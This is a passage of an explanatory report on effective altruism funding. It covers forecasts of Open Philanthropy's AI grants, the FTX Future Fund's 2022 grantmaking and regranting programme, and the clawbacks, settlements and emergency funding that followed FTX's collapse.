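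The most likely explanation is that few people were paying attention. The number of forecasters on the AI question had doubled to 20 by early 2025, but the median was within $1 million of the 2021 figure and the middle half of the distribution had narrowed only slightly. Some of the original forecasters may never have updated their answers. The median rose by about $10 million when three more people joined in the last months before the question closed, but it needed to more than quadruple to be accurate.

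The median forecast for AI grants in 2030 has moved further, rising fourfold from $39 million in 2021 to $157 million in mid-November 2025. The later figure came from 20 forecasters, with the middle half between $66.5 million and $473 million. It is still less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion over the year.

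The median forecast for total grants in 2030 was $929 million in November 2025, almost the same as in 2021. Unless the forecasts have moved a great deal since then, they imply that Coefficient Giving will grant less to all its causes in 2030 than it expects to commit to AI in 2026. Such a decline is possible, because a donor who gives faster than the fortune grows eventually has to slow down, and 2026 could be a peak. But the slow movement of the 2025 questions suggests that some of these forecasts are old.

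### Two questions about other donors

Dillon also asked yes-or-no questions about donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. The first was whether effective altruism would have another donor in 2026 on the scale of Good Ventures in 2020, a year when Open Philanthropy granted $271 million. In 2021, 24 forecasters put the chance at 51 per cent. Dillon agreed with another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, that Bankman-Fried was the most likely candidate, and he noticed that the forecast had stayed about the same through several weeks of good news about Bankman-Fried's wealth.

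The loss of that candidate lowered the forecast less than one might expect. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will there be another donor on the scale of 2020 Good Ventures* (2021) had 76 forecasters and a median of 40 per cent, with the middle half of forecasts between 30 and 50 per cent. Attention has since turned to people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The question closed to new forecasts on 31 May 2026 and should resolve on 1 January 2027. Either outcome will be weak evidence about the quality of the 2021 forecast, because 51 per cent is close to even odds.

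The second Metaculus question, *Will Sam Bankman-Fried have donated $1bn 2021 USD to charitable causes*, was whether he would reach that total before 2031. After 16 days, 17 forecasters put the chance at 62 per cent. By December 2024, when 154 people had forecast, the forecast had fallen to 0.9 per cent. Bankman-Fried had donated about a fifth of the total through the Future Fund when his company went bankrupt.

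The original 62 per cent now looks like a clear miss, but the other 38 per cent covered every way Bankman-Fried could fall short. He might have lost his fortune, lost interest in charity or decided to wait until after 2030. Forecasters had reason to take the last possibility seriously, since he had so far given only millions of dollars a year. The single number doesn't show how likely any forecaster thought a collapse was. A separate question about whether FTX would survive until 2025 would have been more useful to the people about to depend on its money.

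The forecasters reacted far more strongly to the bankruptcy than to the growth in AI grants. Everyone who followed the subject heard about FTX, and the implication for the question was obvious. The AI grants appeared in a database one at a time, and forecasters had to count them to see the increase. So a small group of forecasters may react well enough to a disaster and still miss a gradual increase of several hundred million dollars.

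### What so few forecasters can show

Dillon called the figures speculative, especially those for individual causes. He described the cause forecasts as combined guesses from 6 to 10 people who varied in how well they knew Open Philanthropy and how long they had thought about the questions.

With seven people, one or two unusual opinions can change the median a lot. This may explain why the AI median was lower for 2030 than for 2025. The medians for most other causes were also lower, although forecasters expected the total to nearly double. The six cause medians for 2025 add up to $519 million, slightly more than the median total, while those for 2030 add up to $461 million, about half the median total for that year. Dillon pointed out that medians of skewed forecasts needn't add up to the median total, and that Open Philanthropy might add new causes or expand one or two existing ones enormously.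 But he also suspected that the 2030 questions had attracted different people.

A larger crowd would have made the AI forecast less erratic but probably not much higher. The number of people forecasting AI grants in 2025 more than doubled before the question closed, but the median rose by only 18 per cent. Combining forecasts cancels out mistakes when some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't help when nearly everyone starts from the same past grants and assumes the grantmaker's priorities will stay roughly the same.

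There were also too few questions to tell whether these forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. If six forecasts, one for each cause, were perfectly calibrated and independent, there would be a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of at least one outcome landing above its 90th percentile. A single large miss on AI is therefore compatible with good forecasting. The actual forecasts are not independent, since more money for one cause could mean less for another.

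Forecasters did slightly better on the question about AI grants in 2021 alone. The 27 forecasters' median was $50.3 million, fairly close to the $64.1 million that Open Philanthropy granted, and the outcome was well inside the middle half of the forecast. However, they could keep forecasting until August 2021, by which time the database already listed some of the grants. A good forecast for the current year also does not show that people can foresee a change in a donor's priorities four years away.

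Changes at Open Philanthropy made some questions hard to resolve. It turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, and a comment on Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards Criminal Justice Reform* (2021) listed three ways to resolve the question. Metaculus could count Just Impact's grants as Open Philanthropy's, count Good Ventures' grants to the cause, or enter zero if Open Philanthropy itself gave nothing. A forecaster who correctly predicted how much money would reach criminal justice groups could score well or badly depending on which option Metaculus chose.

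Dillon thought future authors should work harder to attract forecasters, perhaps by asking yes-or-no questions, which were more popular in his series. A question such as "Will Open Philanthropy grant more than $200 million for AI risk in 2025?" might have drawn three times as many people, but their answers would not show whether they expected $210 million or $1 billion. Asking several such questions with different thresholds would recover some of that detail but divide the forecasters' time again.

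Dillon would have trusted an internal projection from Open Philanthropy far more than the forecasts he had collected, and he expected the forecasters to move towards such a projection if it became public. When a reader asked whether the organisation might share its projections, another doubted that it had very concrete ones and thought it planned to fund everything that looked very promising and keep looking for more. If so, even the people making the grants in 2021 could not have told Dillon's forecasters much about its grants in 2025.

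## The Future Fund's plan for 2022 and the grants it made

In the summer of 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Sam Bankman-Fried a 62 per cent chance of donating $1 billion by the end of 2030. Seven months later, his foundation launched the Future Fund and said it might be able to spend that much in one year.

### The February 2022 announcement

On 28 February 2022, the FTX Future Fund announced that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding projects it found. Its staff treated good projects as scarce and money as plentiful, much as Todd had the previous summer.

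The $1 billion figure described how much the fund could give. According to CryptoGlobe's *Billion Dollar Philanthropy FTX Announces New Fund to Improve Humanity's Long-Term Prospects* (2022), Bankman-Fried hoped to donate over $1 billion in the next few years, which suggests a few hundred million a year. The fund gave no probabilities for its two figures, which were a factor of ten apart, so the total for almost any active first year would fall between them. The closest thing to a central forecast came in May, when William MacAskill, a member of the fund's team, assumed, for a calculation, that it would grant $300 million that year.

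The team had four members at launch. Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive, and the others were MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by June. Four people can't investigate hundreds of millions of dollars of grants in the usual way, so their main goal for 2022 was to test methods of giving that could scale. They started with an open call for applications and a regranting programme, and staff also made grants to projects they already knew about.

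The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, or 4 per cent. It had hoped to attract founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the movement or working on its causes. It had also asked for projects that could start small and grow enormously, but some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. Reviewing the applications took about twice as long as the team had hoped, and by June the fund had no plans for another round in the next few months.

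One reader thought three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to develop a fundable idea. If that is right, the open call was a poor test of whether such founders exist.

### How regranting worked

In regranting, a funder lets other people choose grants with its money. The Future Fund did this because, according to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022), large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund invited 21 people to try the programme, then expanded it to more than 100 in April.

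Each regrantor received a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, which expired after about six months. A regrantor found a project, talked to the people behind it and recommended a grant. The fund's staff then checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, usually within 72 hours. They largely deferred to the regrantor on whether the project was promising. If they approved the grant, the fund paid the recipient directly. It also paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of that pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same project itself.

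One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach's offer from a law firm was about to expire. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he accepted it.

More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a simplified form but had no budget of their own. The fund partly randomised who joined each group, which would have helped it compare the two methods later.

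By mid-June, regrantors had used about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them. Over half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund judged that it would have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantors. It also found that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' own hours.

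The fund kept the regrantors' names private. Some readers wanted a public list so that applicants could approach the right person, but others replied that applicants would swamp the regrantors and tailor projects to suit them. The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether regrantors were favouring their friends.

MacAskill described the programme as a way to diversify funding, because somebody with an unusual idea could now take it to many people. The programme did spread decisions among more people, but every regrantor's budget came from the same few people's wealth. A recipient with grants from three regrantors was therefore no safer from a collapse of FTX than one with a single grant from the staff.

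### The June 2022 totals

FTX Future Fund's *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022), the fund's own account of its first three and a half months, confirms the total that later writers repeat of about $132 million in 262 grants and investments.

| Route | Number | Amount | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $5 million (1 grant) |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million (60 grants) |
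| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | $5 million (15 grants) |
| **Total** | **262** | **$132 million** | **$20 million (76 grants)** |

(The fund rounded its figures, so the rows don't add up exactly, and it gave the open-call total as both $26 million and $27 million.)

An organisation could receive money more than once, so the 262 entries are not a count of recipients. Some entries were investments, such as $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants.

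Staff chose fewer than a tenth of the grants, but those grants accounted for more than half of the money. HelixNano, Longview Philanthropy (a grantmaking organisation) and the Centre for Effective Altruism together received about $39 million, or 30 per cent of the total. The fund's leaders had ties to some of these recipients. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that Longview's website listed Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers.

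The fund passed its $100 million minimum early, but mostly through staff-led grants, the method Open Philanthropy already used. Without those grants, it would have committed about $58 million by June. The team had expected that this method couldn't grow enormously and that other funders would have supported most of the best projects anyway, and its experience confirmed both.

### How much went to AI safety

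The fund's June table lists AI at $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. Secondary accounts sometimes give about $32 million, which may be a later total. If AI kept the same 15 per cent share, $32 million would correspond to about $210 million in grants overall, which is one version of the fund's total for September, though the match could be a coincidence.

Twenty million dollars in three and a half months was still a lot for this field. Open Philanthropy had granted $64.1 million for AI risk in all of 2021.

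AI projects received 76 of the 262 grants, a larger share than they received of the money. Regrantors made 60 of those 76, and many of these grants paid for one person or a short project. For example, Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and the ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students over nine weeks. The larger awards included $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory at Cornell and $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model.

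A broader definition of AI safety funding would raise the total. The fund classed $34 million as support for effective altruism, and some of the recipients also helped AI safety researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, received $2 million for work that included running LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers publish. The share of the $34 million that went to AI safety can't be determined precisely, so the $20 million figure is better for comparing the fund with other funders.

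### The September totals and the pace

Sources give two different totals for the fund's grants as of 1 September 2022. Kahn wrote that the fund said it had awarded $160 million. But ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) attributed the $160 million to the fund's staff alone and added more than $50 million from regrantors.

Both versions fit the June figures. Staff-led grants and the open call had reached about $100 million by then, and another $25 million or so was likely to follow soon, so $160 million by September is plausible for staff decisions alone. But adding the $25 million to the June total of $132 million gives $157 million, which is very close to Kahn's figure. Inside Philanthropy's later count of more than $190 million falls between the totals the two versions imply, so it doesn't show which is right.

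*Future Fund*, a reference page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, gives a lifetime total of only about $100 million. That is too low for commitments, which had already passed $100 million in June. The fund's public list of grants is also incomplete. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on 31 August, had later disappeared from the website.

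| Commitments | Ratio to $100 million minimum | Ratio to MacAskill's $300 million | Ratio to $1 billion maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June: $132 million | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 1 September: $160 million | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 1 September: $210 million | 2.10 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

To reach $1 billion by the end of December, the fund needed to commit about $100 million a month. Up to mid-June it averaged about $38 million. Over the next two and a half months it averaged $11 million or $31 million, depending on which September total is right. At those rates, the year-end total would have been roughly $205 million or $335 million. MacAskill's guess of $300 million was therefore reasonable, though perhaps high, and the fund was never close to reaching its $1 billion maximum.

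The fund had planned to *distribute* at least $100 million, however, and these totals count promises. Some of the money never reached the recipients.

### Where the cash had to come from

A gift of $1 billion would have been about 4 per cent of Bankman-Fried's estimated $24 billion, a seemingly modest share for someone who intended to give nearly all of it away. CryptoPotato noted at the launch that it was also 2.5 times what FTX had just raised in its latest funding round, which implies a round of $400 million. When investors buy newly issued shares, their money goes to the company, so the founders had to pay for grants by selling their own shares, borrowing against them or taking money out of their businesses.

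The plan therefore depended on FTX holding its value and on the founders being able to turn some of that value into cash, though Todd had warned that large sales would probably crash the price. Multi-year grants depended on these conditions for longer. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, received $1 million to employ two people for three years. Unless the fund paid the full grant at the start, the later salaries depended on FTX's value in 2024 or 2025.

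MacAskill's own calculation made the same assumption. He supposed that the movement would spend only the return on its donors' wealth, which he put at 5 per cent a year after inflation, or about $2 billion. If the Future Fund granted $300 million, it would fall $1.2 billion short of the return on Bankman-Fried's and Gary Wang's assets, so that return was $1.5 billion, or three-quarters of the total.

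This treats shares in a private cryptocurrency exchange like an endowment with a steady 5 per cent return, but the shares were hard to sell and their value was far less predictable.

Kahn reported that another crypto entrepreneur, Ben Delo, who co-founded the exchange BitMEX, had promised to give away much of his wealth and had donated to effective altruist groups, according to a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. US prosecutors charged Delo in October 2020, and he pleaded guilty in 2022 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act.

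### What people expected in 2022

MacAskill warned that funding could fall a lot, especially if FTX crashed, but he expected it to grow. Before FTX, he hadn't known whether Tuna and Moskovitz's support was a fluke, but a second huge fortune made him think the movement could keep attracting very rich donors. He thought funding might increase by tens of billions of dollars within five years and urged people to prepare for that possibility in particular, because the extra money would let them do more good.

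That argument is incomplete, because an organisation that hires for growth that never comes may have to lay off the new staff. Scenarios with less money therefore deserve at least as much preparation.

The FTX fortune also changed his view of how much outreach was worth. He estimated that about $200 million of spending on the movement had produced more than $30 billion in potential donations, a return of 150 to 1. To illustrate, he calculated that if Bankman-Fried gave away his fortune and none of the other roughly 7,000 people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge gave anything, the average pledge would still be worth $2 million. That was about 30 times an early estimate of $70,000, which some people had called too optimistic.

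Using the $190 million that Inside Philanthropy counted in Future Fund grants instead of the fortune makes each pledge worth about $27,000, less than half the early estimate. This isn't a fair value for the pledge, because it leaves out Bankman-Fried's other donations and everything the other members gave. But it shows how much of MacAskill's result came from counting money that nobody had yet donated.

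Others found the new money uncomfortable. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* describes living on about $12,000 a year after university and finding it surreal to be able to apply for a salary five times as large. The best-known criticism was *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022), published on 12 April. Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile but saw two dangers in it.

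One concern was that outsiders, and some committed members, saw free dinners, transatlantic flights and all-expenses-paid student retreats and concluded that the movement was wasteful and self-serving. Another was that money could distort people's judgement. Students had less reason to question the movement's ideas if it paid them to run university groups and flew them to conferences around the world. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but followed the money anyway. He suggested publishing rough cost-benefit estimates for large programmes, booking cheaper hotels and flights, and making clear that grants didn't depend on agreeing with the funder.

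A commenter posting as evhub described the opposite reaction in the most popular early reply. When he first encountered effective altruism, its reluctance to spend money on things that passed a cost-benefit test had made him doubt that people took their ideals seriously. Ben West said that job candidates more often asked him why salaries weren't higher than why they were so high. Todd argued that frugality had once been a good sign of altruism because it was hard to fake, but that it also put off people who wanted an ordinary family life and led groups to save small sums in ways that hurt their main goals. He thought the movement needed other signals, such as people giving away 10 per cent of their income.

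MacAskill addressed the same complaints in a May post on the EA Forum, which drew 185 comments. He agreed that extravagance was a risk but thought the movement was more likely to fail by being too timid. He calculated that spending $200 on a student's retreat would pay for itself if it had a one in 500,000 chance of producing someone who donated $100 million, and he believed the true chance was far higher. The arithmetic is correct, but his evidence for the probability came largely from FTX.

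Rosenfeld and most of the people who replied to him worried about how abundant money would affect the movement rather than whether the money would last. A commenter on MacAskill's post predicted that a rush of money would attract people willing to deceive donors, that donors might then withdraw their support, and that the movement could be surprised by how little of the "pledged" money it ever received. He was right that the pledges were fragile, though the problem turned out to be with the donor rather than with donors' trust in the movement.

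### Falling wealth before the collapse

Technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell during 2022, and estimates of how much the movement's funds lost varied. *The 3rd wave of EA is coming* (2022) predicted a lasting two- to fivefold increase in the money moved each year, with the caveat that this wasn't a proper forecast. A commenter objected that committed funds had almost tripled between 2020 and 2021 and that the crypto crash had since wiped out about half of the gain. That would be a fall of about a third from the peak. He gave no source, and Ugarte's more detailed estimate in July 2022 was only slightly below Todd's from the year before.

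How analysts value private companies may explain part of the difference. The price of a cryptocurrency or a Facebook share changes every day, but a private company's valuation can stay the same until investors buy shares again. An estimate that used FTX's last funding round would have missed any later fall in the company's value.

Estimates of Moskovitz's wealth still disagreed too. In November, Kahn put it at $6.8 billion, little more than half of Inside Philanthropy's figure.

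By July Todd thought the overhang was gone, but nobody seems to have published a lower forecast for the Future Fund before it closed. In June its staff planned to continue regranting until October, test prizes and recruit founders, and mentioned no budget cut. On 11 October, ChainCatcher was still reporting the original range of $100 million to $1 billion.

### Our World in Data's decision

Some prospective recipients looked into the foundation before taking its money. An employee of the University of California, Irvine, wrote in the comments on the launch announcement that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's tax-exempt status. Without proof, it couldn't accept the fund's 10 per cent limit on overhead charges. This was a routine check of legal status, and passing it would have revealed little about the foundation's finances.

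The Centre for Effective Altruism, which received about $14 million from the fund, had listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings with the UK charity regulator. Kahn reported that the centre was trying to manage the risk with better systems and financial forecasting.

Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on problems such as poverty, disease and war, applied to the Future Fund but refused the $7.5 million the fund offered. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, told Kahn that its trustees rejected the offer after due diligence and other checks. If the fund still counted the offer in its September total, that total was about 4 or 5 per cent too high.

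Roser spoke after FTX had gone bankrupt, and he didn't explain what the checks had found. The trustees may have objected to the source of the money, the conditions of the grant or something else. His account is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the collapse from outside. In November 2022, Our World in Data had no Future Fund money to replace or return.

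## Unpaid grants, clawbacks and emergency funding after November 2022

Many other recipients were holding Future Fund money, or still waiting for it, when FTX ran out of cash. Within days they learned that unpaid grants would probably never arrive. They might also have to return grants they had already received.

### The days of the collapse

On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research held much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had created. On 6 November, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to take their money out of FTX, which stopped most withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy FTX, subject to checking its accounts, and pulled out the next day.

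FTX could not survive the run because it no longer had enough of its customers' deposits to return them. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). He denied wrongdoing, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill, Balwit and Ramakrishnan warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, under a headline about possible "deception or dishonesty", that the team had begun to suspect its donor. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

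### How much went unpaid

Recipients' potential losses depended on how much of their grant had arrived. Some had been promised a grant but had received no money. Others had received one or two instalments and had hired staff expecting the rest. Recipients who had been paid in full had the most to return if the money was clawed back, although they looked safest.

The best figure for unpaid grants comes from the trade magazine Financial Advisor, which reported in December 2022 that about $90 million of Future Fund grants would never reach recipients. The report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, so the figure could easily be wrong by tens of millions of dollars.

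The $90 million figure fits the other totals fairly well. Inside Philanthropy counted more than $190 million in grants, and subtracting $90 million leaves about $100 million that the fund had paid. The EA Forum's reference page gives the same lifetime total, which may therefore be about right for payments. If so, the fund only just distributed the $100 million minimum it had announced in February, and it never paid almost half of what it promised. Using the two competing totals for September instead, the amount paid would be $70 million or $120 million.

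Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the $90 million by cause. If AI projects had the same 15 per cent share as in June, they lost about $14 million. The true figure may be lower, because many of the AI grants were small awards to individuals, which a funder can easily pay all at once.

In April 2023, Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* described researchers at leading institutions who had never received their promised funds, and others who were trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to.

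The clearest documented case of a partly paid grant is a $5 million award to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics. The grant came from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, which was separate from the Future Fund. Fortune (2022) reported that after the collapse, the foundation put the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. ProPublica's leaders told employees they would continue the work with other money. A year later, ProPublica agreed to return what it had already received, so it had to fund the whole project from other sources.

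There is no equally good figure for recipients who had been paid and might have to repay the money. If the fund paid out about $100 million, the estate could have sought at most roughly that much from the fund's grantees, though other parts of FTX had also given money to some of them.

### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, which must be used to pay the people it owed. John Ray, FTX's new chief executive, and his lawyers ran its estate. The money FTX gave away before it failed left less for its customers. To limit such losses, US bankruptcy law lets an estate cancel some earlier payments and recover the money, even from recipients who didn't know anything was wrong.

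It can do this on two main grounds, which work differently.

| | Preferential payment | Fraudulent transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Paid an old debt to one creditor ahead of the others | Moved money to cheat its creditors, or got too little in return while insolvent |
| How far back the federal rule reaches | 90 days before filing | 2 years before filing |
| Earliest date for FTX | 13 August 2022 | 11 November 2020 |
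| Typical defence | The creditor later supplied something new | The recipient acted in good faith and gave value in return |

**Preferential payments.** Suppose a failing company has $200 left, owes ten suppliers $100 each, and pays two of them in full, leaving nothing for the other eight. The estate can take back the $200 and share it equally, so that each supplier receives $20. But if one of the two paid suppliers has since delivered another $100 of goods on credit, that supplier has a defence, because the company received something new after the payment.

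The rule on preferences is hard to apply to grants because it covers payments of debts but not gifts. If the Future Fund had made a legally binding promise, it arguably owed the recipient a debt, and each later instalment paid part of it. Otherwise, the payment was a gift.

Fraudulent transfer claims suit gifts much better and, despite the name, don't require the recipient to have acted dishonestly. The estate can show either that the company meant to hinder or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received much less than the payment was worth. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so every grant it paid fell within the two-year lookback period. State laws can reach back further.

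The usual defence against a clawback requires the recipient to have acted in good faith and to have given something of value in return. A landlord who received $10,000 in rent from FTX had given it the use of an office worth about that much. A charity may have done excellent research with a $10,000 grant, but it gave FTX nothing that creditors could sell. Having already spent the money generally doesn't help the charity's case.

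Court documents list payments from FTX or its foundation to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity that legally housed Lightcone Infrastructure, on six dates in 2022: 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October. All six dates fall within the two years before FTX's bankruptcy filing, and the last three also fall within the 90 days before it.

Grants made through the FTX Foundation involved another step, because the foundation was a separate charity and apparently hadn't filed for bankruptcy itself. The law also allows an estate to follow money from its first recipient to later ones. One commenter on a December post by Molly (2022), of Open Philanthropy's legal team, thought the estate had an almost unbeatable claim against the foundation, since several of its directors had taken part in the fraud. The estate could then pursue the grantees as later recipients.

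Another commenter, who was not a US bankruptcy lawyer, suggested three defences. The estate might be able to recover only payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, the foundation might have given value by making the grants it existed to make, and FTX might have been solvent when it paid out some of the money. Someone replied that fraudulent-transfer claims have no 90-day limit and that the grants left FTX's creditors no better off. The solvency defence is stronger, but it matters much less if the estate can prove that FTX's leaders intended to defraud people. Recipients who settled never had to test these arguments in court.

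### Two years of waiting

In December 2022, FTX invited recipients to return money voluntarily. It said it would sue those who didn't and would ask for interest from the date of each lawsuit. Molly advised grantees to see a bankruptcy lawyer first and to get a written release of claims in exchange for any repayment. Without a release, a grantee who returned the money could still face a second demand for it.

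Returning money quickly could also save tax. One commenter pointed out that a self-employed researcher in the US might owe tax on a 2022 grant and get no matching relief for repaying it in 2023.

In early February 2023, FTX told recipients of payments to return the money by the end of the month. The notices did not mention the Future Fund directly, and none of its grantees had received a formal demand letter by April, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023). The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims.

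That deadline passed in November 2024, and the estate apparently did not extend it. After that, a US recipient was probably safe unless the estate had already filed a court complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to allow more time. A demand letter alone did not preserve the estate's claim. Recipients abroad could be less certain. One grantee in New Zealand noted that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local counsel to pursue a small grant. Another grantee waited for the US deadline to pass and then donated the whole grant to GiveWell's top charities and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

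Until then, careful recipients had to treat their grants as possible debts. They couldn't do the work the grants were for without spending money they might have to repay.

### Settlements

Effective Ventures was the legal home of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can. Its British and American charities settled with the FTX estate in late 2023. They paid back $26,786,503, which Effective Ventures described as 100 per cent of what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to the court motion that Habryka publicised, the American charity paid $22.5 million of this, so the British one would have paid about $4.3 million.

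Most of the American charity's share had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. About $750,000 had been for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual AI safety researchers.

Effective Ventures paid part of the settlement with funds that another donor had agreed to put towards it, not with leftover FTX money. It didn't name the donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures promised that new donations would not go to the FTX estate, but the donor's charitable money still went to FTX's creditors when it could have paid for new work.

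Lightcone had a much harder time. Besides LessWrong, it ran the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe, and an office that some of them used. In June 2024, Protos reported that the estate was demanding $5 million, which the estate claimed had helped Lightcone buy the Rose Garden Inn, a former hotel in Berkeley. Lightcone disputed the amount and the purpose, saying it had received about $4 million and, before FTX collapsed, had spent almost all of it on the programmes FTX wanted to support.

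Lightcone says it offered the estate a large fraction of its remaining assets, roughly $700,000 to $900,000. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and then went to court. By another account, neither Lightcone nor CFAR had answered several earlier attempts by the estate to contact them.

Lightcone had also run out of money by early 2023, partly because of a renovation, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It asked its two largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made a grant without saying whether it was for that purpose. Lightcone said the grant barely covered its existing liabilities. By its own account, it offered the estate a settlement larger than the amount it had raised for repayment.

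Other recipients returned their money with less public dispute. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers working on risks such as AI, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Stanford University decided in September 2023 to return its FTX gifts (Pollard and Randles, 2023). The estate had also sued Bankman-Fried's parents, whose lawyers called its allegations completely false.

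The bankruptcy of Bernard Madoff's investment firm had given grantees some hope of repaying less than the full amount. A commenter on Molly's post noted that the firm's trustee had dropped or not brought 533 claims because of hardship. He had also settled with Hadassah, a charity that supports a hospital, for about 58 per cent of the disputed money, and had not pursued $84 million that a foundation had already given to charity. However, his benchmark for people who had acted in good faith was still 95 per cent. Effective Ventures' full repayment was therefore close to the usual terms for a large recipient that could pay.

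The small size of their grants probably protected many individual researchers from clawbacks better than any legal defence did. For example, the fund had given one researcher $37,500 for AI safety work. At the $2,000 an hour that one observer gave as the rate for the estate's lawyers, 19 hours of work to recover the grant would have cost more than the grant itself.

A failed donor can cost a recipient more than the missing payments, as an invented example shows. A research group has received $200,000 of a $300,000 grant and spent $180,000 of it on salaries when the donor fails. The group has $20,000 left, but it needs $120,000 to finish the project and $200,000 to repay the estate in full. It is therefore $300,000 short, although only $100,000 of the grant went unpaid. If the group had never applied, it would have no project but also no debt. These figures exclude legal fees and the time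 managers spend on the dispute.

Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures also tightened its checks on donors, expanded its legal staff and decided to turn all its projects into separate legal entities, which it expected to take one to two years.

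### Emergency funding

On the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder in the same fields, paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community while it worked out how far to raise its standard for grants. It promised to honour existing commitments, keep considering urgent requests and prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees. It still expected to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades.

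Open Philanthropy hoped to have more clarity in about a month. It announced the end of the pause after 81 days, on 30 January 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. A young organisation with two months of salaries in the bank could have closed in that time unless it qualified for one of the exceptions.

The main exception was Open Philanthropy's special call for affected grantees. People could apply if the Future Fund had never paid some or all of their grant, if they wanted to set aside money to return to creditors, or if the collapse had hurt them in some other way, for example because they had been expecting money from a regrantor. The short form asked applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund instead of writing a new proposal.

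The call didn't guarantee anyone a replacement grant. Open Philanthropy judged each project by its usual standard, which was now higher, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. But it gave some weight to stability because the shock had been so sudden. Applicants without a pressing deadline could expect an answer within about six weeks.

A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks. This might cost little if the estate sued few people, and it would let grantees get on with their work without worrying. Open Philanthropy said it didn't expect to offer such a guarantee. Another commenter argued that a guarantee could backfire. If a poor philosophy student negligently breaks your leg, you probably won't sue, because the student can't pay, but you are much more likely to sue if you learn that the student has insurance. A public guarantee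 could likewise have given the estate a reason to sue hundreds of grantees it would otherwise have left alone.

The same commenter separated the legal risk from what he called a moral one. Some recipients felt they should return money that might have come from defrauded customers, even if no court would make them. He suggested that a funder could match whatever grantees returned from their own funds, so that they wouldn't be too quick to decide they had a moral duty to return money at someone else's expense.

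Commenters also disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should spend. One wanted a large increase over the following year. Another supported an increase, arguing that the researchers, the project ideas and the work of vetting them were still there, so an extra dollar should now achieve an unusual amount. He suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of its grants it liked best and starting with those.

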